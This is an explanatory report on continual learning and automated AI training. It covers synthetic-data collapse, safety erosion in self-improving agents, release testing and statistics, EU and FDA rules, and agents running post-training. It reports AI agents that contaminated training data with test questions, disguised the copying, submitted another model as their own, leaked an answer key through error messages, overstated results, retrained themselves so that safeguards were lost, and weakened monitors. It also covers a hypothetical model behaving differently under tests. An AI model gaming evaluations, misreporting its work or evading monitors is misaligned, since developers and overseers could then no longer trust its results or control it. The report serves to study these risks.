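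A very simple model shows why. Suppose its only job is to estimate an average from n measurements, and each round adds n synthetic measurements drawn around the latest estimate. Let V be the variance of the first estimate's error. If the synthetic data replace the old data, each round adds a fresh error of the same size:

variance after 50 rounds = 50 × V

If the data accumulate, the new batch is only one part in k of the total in round k, so its error counts less:

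variance after 50 rounds = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/2500) × V ≈ 1.6 × V

The second figure never exceeds about 1.65 × V, however many rounds follow. It also never falls below V, whereas 50 batches of real measurements would have reduced the variance to V/50. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports the same disadvantage for larger models, where accumulating synthetic data avoids collapse but gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

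A deployed loop usually meets a third condition, which is that every round includes some new real data. Cursor's model writes the code, but programmers supply the requests and decide which edits to keep. In Dong and colleagues' loop, the games return the result of each move. Both sources add information the model didn't have, which should prevent the simplest form of collapse. But if a company discards each round's data after training, older knowledge remains only in the weights, where later training can overwrite it. The protection is also weaker when most of the text is synthetic and only another model checks it, as with the 5,000 rephrasing examples NVIDIA generated from four corrected cases.

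In some runs of Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the teacher took on 5% of the student's weights after every step, so the student's quirks passed into the teacher and then into the training targets. In the four-subject sequence, this version collapsed after the third subject and stayed near zero. When trained on mathematics alone, it scored 34.4% on the competition problems, compared with 56.4% for a version with a frozen teacher. Periodically copying the student into the teacher, and keeping the teacher frozen between copies, raised the score to 57.5%. A loop can therefore learn from its own outputs, but the teacher shouldn't change with every update.

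### How safety behaviour erodes

Refusing harmful requests is a learned behaviour, so further training can weaken it. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when a customer fine-tunes a model on harmless data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied this weakening in agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

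One study updated models' weights using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model writes coding problems and learns by solving them. The study ran the method for 200 training steps and tested the models' responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. In a separate case, a computer-use agent that had avoided phishing sites began clicking on them after training itself.

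Keeping the weights fixed didn't prevent the problem. The table shows how often two agents refused requests for harmful code. One had stored lessons from three rounds of software tasks, and the other used a workflow that an optimiser had spent 20 rounds improving for coding problems. The last column shows the effect of adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt.

| What changed | Before | After | With the instruction |
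|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder 480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5 72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and either combined them or chose the best. This favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was for malicious software.

The tool results are alarming but are weaker evidence of erosion, because they don't compare an agent before and after a series of changes. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of 25 test cases. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused to turn those projects into tools only 7.3% of the time. An instruction to check for safety first raised that rate to 69%.

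Erosion can also be sudden. The researchers ran a customer-service agent with a memory through 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the rate of unsafe behaviour precisely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

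These runs are short compared with commercial use. A company on a five-hour cycle would reach its hundredth update in three weeks, and each update may contain many training steps. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". The customer-service agent is a small example, since it would have passed a safety test at round 50 and failed the same test ten conversations later.

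## Testing and releasing each new version

When weights change only during training, a company can test every new checkpoint before anyone uses it, then release it to more people as it gathers evidence. Testing before release protects users only from changes made before the test, and the customer-service agent changed between two tests.

### From finished checkpoint to full release

Suppose engineers have trained a new checkpoint of a coding agent to handle empty lists. They first run the regression suite, a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. Some of the tasks involve empty lists and show whether the fix worked, while the rest check that the agent's other abilities haven't gotten worse. Engineers have to keep these tasks out of the training data, or the model may pass by remembering the answers.

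Safety tests come next. They include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them (to catch a model that now refuses too much), and documents with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Even if the model handles all 300 harmful requests in a test safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Engineers then run a sample of recorded traffic through both versions and compare the results. Recent requests resemble current use more closely than an old test suite does. But in a conversation with several turns, the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer, so the comparison becomes unreliable once the two versions' answers differ. Agents also need a sandbox, so that a replayed task doesn't send a real email twice.

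If the checkpoint passes, the company gives it to a small share of users, perhaps 1% or 5%, in a test called a canary release. This quickly reveals crashes, slow answers and runaway costs. An A/B test on a larger share then measures whether people get better results. The company randomly assigns each user to one version, because switching models in the middle of a job would confuse the user and distort the measurement.

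*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes two other ways to test a version with outside users. A developer can put it on a public site such as LMArena, where people compare answers from different models, or give selected business customers a private preview. Previews can reveal problems in specialised work that public sites rarely cover.

Finally, the company raises the share of users on the new version in steps until everyone has it. If it keeps the old version loaded on some servers, it can switch users back within minutes. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025.

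Rolling back a model doesn't restore files an agent has deleted or remove notes it has saved in a user's memory. Rollback also gets harder when training continues. If a company on a five-hour cycle finds a fault after three days, about 14 newer checkpoints descend from the faulty one and may share the fault. The company has to return to the last good checkpoint and decide which data collected since then are safe to use, so it needs a record of each checkpoint's parent and training data.

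Companies rarely publish who approves what, but a typical division of the work looks like this:

| Step | What software can decide | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Whether the scores meet the pass marks | Which tasks matter, and whether to excuse a failure |
| Safety tests | Whether most answers are acceptable | Borderline answers and the acceptable failure rate |
| Recorded traffic | Which results differ | Whether an unfamiliar difference is a fault |
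| Small share of users | Whether to stop after a jump in errors | The size of the share and the stopping rule |
| A/B test | Whether a difference exceeds chance | Whether a gain justifies a loss elsewhere |
| Wider release | When to take the next planned step | Whether to release a major change at all |
| Rollback | Whether an alarm has gone off | Whether to go back over a fault that no alarm covers |

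Software can apply any rule stated in numbers, but it can't judge how much a tester's vague unease should count. OpenAI overrode that kind of unease when it released the GPT-4o update.

### Detecting a one-point drop

Suppose the new checkpoint actually completes 79% of tasks instead of 80%. The number of tasks each version needs in an A/B test is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

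Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. z₁ sets how often the test raises a false alarm when nothing has changed, and z₂ sets how often it catches a real drop of this size. For 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of catching the drop, they are 1.645 and 0.842:

n = 6.18 × (0.1600 + 0.1659) / 0.0001 ≈ 20,100

So the company needs about 40,000 tasks in total.

The formula assumes that every task is independent, but one person's tasks tend to succeed or fail together. If each user contributes 20 tasks and the correlation between the outcomes of a user's tasks is 0.05, the company needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many tasks, or about 39,000 per version.

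Testing on recorded traffic is more efficient because both versions attempt the same tasks, which removes most of the variation in difficulty. If the old version alone succeeds on 3.5% of tasks and the new version alone on 2.5%, detecting the same one-point drop takes about 3,700 tasks. With a set of 300 questions, the size of NVIDIA's, the test would catch that drop only about one time in six. Testing this way requires an automatic check of the results, since no user is there to react to them.

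### Releasing every five hours

A product with 100,000 tasks a day collects about 20,800 in five hours, which is too few for the A/B test above. Suppose the company makes 100 releases in about three weeks, and ten of them lower the success rate by one point while the other 90 don't change it. The table shows the expected results of a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test of each release | Tasks on the new version | Drops caught | Drops missed | False alarms |
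|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of users for five hours | 1,040 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Half of users for five hours | 10,400 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Half of users for ten hours | 20,800 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

The smallest test misses most regressions, and most of its alarms are false. The longest test works much better, but waiting for each result would halve the number of releases.

Watching more measures adds false alarms. If software checks ten unrelated measures at the 5% level, a harmless release has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm, so about 36 of the 90 would need investigation. Checking each measure at the 0.5% level brings that chance back to about 5%, but the test then needs about 38,000 tasks per version to keep its 80% chance of catching a one-point drop. Checking the results repeatedly while the test runs also adds false alarms, unless the company uses a statistical method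 designed for repeated checks.

The company could instead release a version only when the data show that it is at most one point worse than the old one. That would stop most regressions. But if each test ran on 5% of users for five hours, the rule would also block about four out of five versions that were exactly as good as the old one, for lack of data.

A better defence against slow decline is to keep a small group of users on an older version. Suppose 50 updates each lower performance by 0.2 points, as in the earlier example of drift. Detecting one such drop would take about 500,000 tasks per version, while detecting the ten-point gap between the first version and the fiftieth would take about 230 per version. Some users have to go about ten days without improvements, but the company can see the total effect of the updates.

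Heavy traffic solves only part of the problem. Even at Tab's 400 million requests a day, a programming language that accounts for one request in 10,000 appears in only about 8,300 requests over five hours. More traffic also doesn't make users complain sooner about problems they would otherwise report next month.

### Why safety assessments assume a fixed model

Each of these tests applies to a particular checkpoint. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute tests a model and writes a report, which remains useful because users get the same model. If the weights keep changing while people use the model, the report no longer describes the model they are using.

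In the initiative's hypothetical example, a coding assistant called CodeBot learns from every accepted or rejected suggestion. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users push back when it refuses, and since most of them have good reasons, it learns to give in. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and respond to them more cautiously. The original safety test results no longer apply, even though nobody has attacked the model. Constant retesting might make the problem worse if the model also learns from the tests.

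CodeBot is an extreme case, and the initiative accepts that leading general models don't yet learn this way. Cursor's cycle falls between the two. Cursor runs its own tests on each checkpoint before release and doesn't change the checkpoint while people are using it. But if an outside assessment took three weeks, Cursor would have released about a hundred newer versions by the time it finished.

The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before someone must reassess it, logging what it learns, separating the weights that hold safety behaviour from those that learn, and giving regulators continuous access. A drift limit is the easiest to picture, since developers already measure KL divergence, but an average can hide a large change for a small group. If a model changes only for the 2% of users who are easiest to manipulate, its divergence for them can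 be 50 times the average. The initiative also hopes researchers will learn to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, though it acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

Developers can also test the updating process itself, along with the latest version it produced. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) recommends this for robots that choose some of their own experiences, because a fixed test set shows little about how they will adapt. A software company could run a copy of its model through 100 rounds of updates on recorded traffic mixed with some dishonest feedback, repeating the safety tests every ten rounds. This would show whether the process tends to erode safety, though real users would still do things the recording didn't include.

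### When safety training no longer comes last

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, raises a concern about the order of training. Developers currently finish a model's safety training and testing before release, so no later training can undo the result. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls this the "last-mover advantage". Safety training loses this advantage when an agent learns on the job, because the job becomes the last stage of training. An agent rewarded for sales, for instance, might learn to manipulate customers.

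The loss would weaken other precautions too. Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's original training data, but an attacker could later teach it to a learning agent one piece at a time. Developers can also have a separate model monitor the agent, but if the agent learns from the monitor's verdicts, it is in effect training to get past the monitor.

How serious this is depends on the kind of learning. Subramani and colleagues worry most about updates that people can't read and that can move a model arbitrarily far from its tested state. Plain-text notes are safer because someone can inspect or delete them. But a developer can't easily test an agent in advance with the months of connected memories it will build up in real work.

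A company that trains in separate rounds can repeat safety training before every release so that it always comes last. The post suggests something similar, along with not training the model on any output that a monitor rejects. Repeating safety training takes time in every cycle and may not be enough. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, extra safety training recovered only part of what a model had lost. Subramani and colleagues expect companies to keep freely learning agents mostly in-house and to release snapshots as fast as they can test them thoroughly. Customers would then get a fixed model again, while the company's own staff would work with the less tested one.

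### Are small updates safer?

Frequent updates also have safety advantages. A small release contains fewer changes, so engineers can find the cause of a fault more easily than in a combined update like GPT-4o's. Reversing a small update also takes little away from users, so a company has less reason to hesitate before doing it.

Fast cycles also let developers fix safety faults sooner. The LessWrong post mentions quick retraining as a possible improvement on adding another line to the system prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which failures caught by live monitoring improve the judges and methods used in training. But it also recommends that monitoring use different techniques from training, so that it can catch what training missed. Monitoring gradually loses that independence if every alarm feeds back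 into training, so a company would need to keep at least one monitor whose findings it never trains on.

Small updates therefore help with reversing changes and dealing with sudden, visible faults. But they make testing harder, because a small loss is much harder to detect than a large one, and the losses can add up. A company can get most of the benefit by releasing small changes often, regularly comparing the current version with a much older one, and repeating the full safety assessment on a set schedule, even if no single update looks important.

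### The EU's rules on later changes

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and many AI medical devices. Ordinary coding assistants don't normally fall into this group. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does this check itself.

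Under the EU AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider must also have assessed those changes in advance (European Commission, *Recital 128*). Article 15 requires developers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

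The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change the exception but postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change.

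CERRE, whose project had input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives two examples of how hard the line is to draw. A personnel department might retrain its recruitment software every year on the latest applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the software may become less accurate for some groups of applicants. Or a vendor might replace the language model inside the product with a newer one. Much depends on how broadly the provider described future changes in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe them as broadly as they can.

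In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that rating to set its alarms on the ward. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now work worse, because their makers tested them with the old ratings. Patients may therefore be less safe, even though neither system on its own has undergone a substantial modification.

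An A/B test can raise a legal question under the EU AI Act, which exempts research and testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. Each trial on users could count as a release under a strict reading, but a loose reading would let companies avoid the rules by calling a release a test.

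Responsibility is harder to assign when customers change the model through use. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines an insurance agent whose daily work gradually teaches a tool to discriminate illegally. The developer had prevented such discrimination in the original model, and another company had adapted that model for insurers. The agent caused the change but had the least chance of understanding it. This problem would be smaller at a company that trains one shared model centrally, because the company chooses which users' reactions to train on.

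### Medical devices and company policies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also authorise changes to a device in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For software that finds tumours in scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as accuracy stays above a stated level for every patient group. If an update fails the test, the manufacturer doesn't release it. This works well for a device with one purpose and a measurable result. A general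 assistant has no comparable list of expected changes, and a company that trains on users' reactions often learns only afterwards what it has taught the model.

AI companies' safety policies have mostly tied new assessments to growth in capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an assessment at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered major new models and smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability.

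Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies, but the older versions show why such triggers suit occasional releases better than continuous ones. On a five-hour cycle, a company could release nearly 900 checkpoints in six months. A model could also become more flattering or less likely to refuse harmful requests without setting off a capability-based trigger, as long as its skills stayed the same.

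## AI agents that run the fine-tuning

A company could produce 900 checkpoints in six months only if software did most of the work on each one. Computers have always executed the training run itself, and AI agents are now taking over the work around it, from the point where the data are ready to the point where there is a checkpoint to test.

### From a dataset to a checkpoint

An engineer or agent first chooses a training method. SFT suits good example answers, DPO suits pairs of better and worse answers, and RL suits tasks that a program can check. The next steps are to pick settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and to write code that puts every example into the format the model expects. A short trial on a small sample exposes bugs and shows how long the full run will take.

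Someone then has to watch the run. If the loss jumps, the learning rate is probably too high. If the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on examples held back from training, the model is memorising. Some faults don't show up in the loss. For example, if the training code marks the end of an answer differently from the servers, the finished model may not stop when it should. The engineer therefore also tests the checkpoint and reads some of its outputs before deciding whether to change the data, the settings or the method.

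*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of an agent doing all this. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre processor, to make a small Google model better at HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The agent started with the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has been trained on large amounts of text but has not had post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

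The agent first tested the base model on 20 problems, and the model solved none of them. The agent then looked for coding datasets online, wrote a script for SFT with LoRA, and added a filter to remove any example that contained a function name from the benchmark. It started training on 203,178 examples, but a time limit stopped the run after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. A five-minute trial would have shown that the whole run would take about 15 hours.

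With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run, but the new checkpoint wouldn't load. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs an extra configuration file because it also handles images, and downloaded the file. The checkpoint then solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and a final run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude fees and less than $30 for the processor. The agent was good at debugging but lost more than half its time to poor planning.

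### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench scores have risen since the first results came out in March 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised them by structuring the agent's work more. AutoTrainess provides set procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. DataMaster has the agent try several ways of building a dataset and record which ones worked. ANDES uses reports on the trained model's faults to decide what synthetic data to generate next. RSI-Dojo instead generates post-training tasks for agents to practise on, so that a model can learn to do post-training through updates to its own weights.

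The first results come from models that their developers have since replaced, but they show in detail what agents found easy and hard. In each run, Rank and colleagues gave an agent one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and asked it to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which made 28 combinations. The agent had ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It wasn't allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring code or submit a different model. A judge model checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

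The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' post-training had gained the least. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%, so progress was fast even before the newer systems.

Results differ widely between the benchmarks, which the overall average doesn't show. The second column of scores is for base models that saw a few solved examples in the prompt and had no further training.

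| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool calls) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench, easy questions | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
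| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |

Except on tool calls, ten hours of training helped about as much as putting a few examples in the prompt. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and both training and examples fix that. Rank and colleagues therefore expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily. Getting to 50% would probably take RL, distillation from a stronger model, or a new method.

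In three cases an agent beat the developers' own version. On BFCL, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent brought another small model, SmolLM3, to 91%, compared with 84% for its developers' version. On GPQA, an agent-trained Gemma model scored 33% and Google's version scored 31%, but with 448 questions a two-point difference could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the agents because they had to improve only one skill, while the developers had to build a general assistant.

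Another reason for caution about the 89% is that the judge detected GPT-5.1 Codex Max training on BFCL's test questions with three of the four base models. The 89% run presumably passed the judge's check, since it would otherwise have received the base score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss violations.

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after a round of SFT, and Opus 4.6 used it on just 3% of its tasks. The agents spent their effort on data and settings rather than on choosing a method, and one worked through ten versions of a script. Many stopped long before the deadline. For example, GPT-5.2 Codex typically used two or three of its ten hours.

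Scores depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. More reasoning sometimes lowered scores, and the same model fell to 17.2% on its high-effort setting. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer reasoning kept filling the model's context, so the scaffold compressed it more often and lost details.

### How the training agents cheated

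In later audits, the judge flagged 23 cases of contaminated data or forbidden models across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, stating in a code comment that it did this to overfit. After several failed runs, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work.

Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged for rule-breaking most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, because the best-performing agent also had the most flags. The link is weak, though, since the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none.

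Some violations may have happened because the agent forgot the rule. Agents were not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this rule and switched to public datasets. At about seven hours, after a series of failures, it used the API to generate data. The rule had probably dropped out of its context by then.

A company that lets an agent handle training faces the same problem with its release gate. If the agent can read the regression suite, it can train the model on those tests, and the new checkpoint will pass whether or not the fix works. An agent can also train on test problems by accident. Opus 4.6 once downloaded a public coding dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval. Keeping the tests on a system the agent can't reach prevents direct copying, but someone still has to check the training data for overlap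 with the tests.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Benchmarks use small models and short deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on their own research, though each counts something different.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes. Part of the rise could therefore come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

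Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. A likely reason is that monitoring mostly means comparing measurements with familiar patterns. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and its faults can be subtle, like the rounding differences that made Cursor's servers and training program produce different results for the same token.

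Even 79% is too low for the process to run by itself. If a training round had six independent steps, each with a 79% chance of needing no help, the whole round would finish without help only 24% of the time.

OpenAI had described its method in September, in an earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026). A model classified each session as a success or a failure, and the analysis left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. But high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system.

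In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates suggest that such a system can do this work some of the time and needs supervision for much of it.

Anthropic tries to measure all its AI research and development, including work that nobody gives to an agent. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it estimates that Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that the estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). AI leads when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while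 people supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. By August it was at least an active collaborator in over 90%, but none of the work had reached level 5.

To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and agents did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. AI judges tend to favour text like their own, so a company's model isn't an ideal judge of its own contribution. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to the same internal data as its own risk teams, which would help.

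The two companies' percentages aren't comparable because OpenAI counts tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic counts all research work. MiniMax uses a third measure when it claims that its agent handles 30–50% of one team's workflow.

Even if the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time, and the rest went on at its old pace, Anthropic would finish its research only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the work that people lead.

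METR, an independent evaluator, looks for signs of acceleration by testing publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding at the company went from staff pasting in snippets from a chatbot in 2023 to agents editing whole files two years later. It is also less certain than it was until recently that researchers will keep deciding what to try. Anthropic compared the next step that a model proposed in a research session with the one the human researcher had chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

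A test by Epoch AI had very different results. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Owen's short answer is that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

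The two results are compatible because choosing an experiment and inventing a method are different problems. Suppose a new checkpoint has become worse at long documents. The cause might be the data mix, the learning rate or the formatting code. Textbooks cover all of these, a small training run can test each one, and every result narrows the possibilities. A model trained on thousands of papers should be good at choosing such experiments.

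Someone who wants a new method has no such list, and early results can mislead. Suppose the standard method scores 60%, while a new one scores 57% at first and 64% once a dozen runs have found the right settings. An agent that keeps whatever scored best so far will drop the new method after one run. Giving every idea a dozen runs would avoid this but may exhaust the agent's budget, because most ideas that score badly at first never improve. If one idea in 50 works, the agent will need about 600 runs on average to find the first.

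False successes make this harder. Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas, two of which work, with a test that catches 80% of real improvements and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. On average, 1.6 real improvements and 4.9 false ones will pass, so about three in four of the agent's apparent discoveries will be wrong. An agent that reports them all will overstate its results even if it reports each test accurately.

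The difficulty is probably both in coming up with the idea and in making it work. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that already knew of the human method, and they did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

A company that retrains a product every few weeks seldom needs a new method. NVIDIA repaired its assistant with LoRA and a few hundred examples, and an agent could probably have run that training. The agent would have had more trouble with the work before training, when NVIDIA's staff had to read 250 complaints to find out which component was failing and what a correct result would look like. PostTrainBench doesn't test that work, because it gives the agent a target and a way to score it. Agents' failure to invent methods matters more for new model generations, where better methods account for some of the progress.

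### Training jobs that weaken safeguards

An agent that can start a training job may do so unexpectedly. Irregular, an AI security company, reported in September 2026 that agents doing routine maintenance had retrained and redeployed their own models, which unintentionally removed some of the models' safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the loss isn't surprising. An engineer who asks an agent to keep a service running may not realize that it could retrain the model to do so.

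On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs code for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

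People can't watch all this work directly. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and software that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Other software scans the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 conversations a week, about 50 of which reach a human reviewer, IT之家 reports. A maintenance job that ends in retraining could easily escape this review, because each step looks like ordinary engineering. Access rights offer firmer protection. A company can let an agent prepare the data and code but require a person's approval to start a run on a live model's weights or to replace the checkpoint that users receive.

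## Reports of fully automated loops and how far one could go

Some companies and researchers report loops that ran without anyone approving each step, and they often call the result self-improvement or self-evolution. Those words could describe a program that spends a night rewriting its own instructions, or a company that lets software retrain and release its product. Five questions help to tell the claims apart:

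1. What did the loop change? Text and scaffolds are easier to inspect and restore than weights, but changes to weights can go further.
2. Who chose the goal? A loop that starts from a benchmark skips the work of finding out where a product fails.
3. Who judged success? If the loop can influence the judge, a higher score may mean nothing.
4. Who approved the release? Most experiments have no users, so nobody had to decide whether the new version was good enough for them.
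5. Did the gain hold on tasks the loop had never seen?

*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey on a personal website, emphasizes the third question most. It describes an agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which AI agents build other agents. The agent couldn't solve its task honestly, so it wrote a program that crashed on purpose and put the answer key in its error messages. The agent then read the messages and submitted the answers.

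### MiniMax's hundred rounds

MiniMax describes an unattended loop in which M2.7, its model from March 2026, worked to improve how well a model writes code. In each of more than 100 rounds, M2.7 read the trajectories of failed tasks, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran the tests, and kept or reversed the change.

The loop found better sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. It also wrote more specific instructions and added a check for agents that get stuck repeating themselves. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests. The loop changed the scaffold and sampling settings without changing the weights, so it automated step 3 of the cycle but not step 5.

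MiniMax doesn't give the starting score or say whether the 30% improvement is relative or in percentage points. From 50%, it could mean a rise to 65% or 80%. MiniMax also reports no result on tasks the loop hadn't used, which matters because keeping the best of many attempts inflates a score. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of 200 test tasks. If 100 rounds each make a change that does nothing, the best round will still score about nine points above the true rate by chance.

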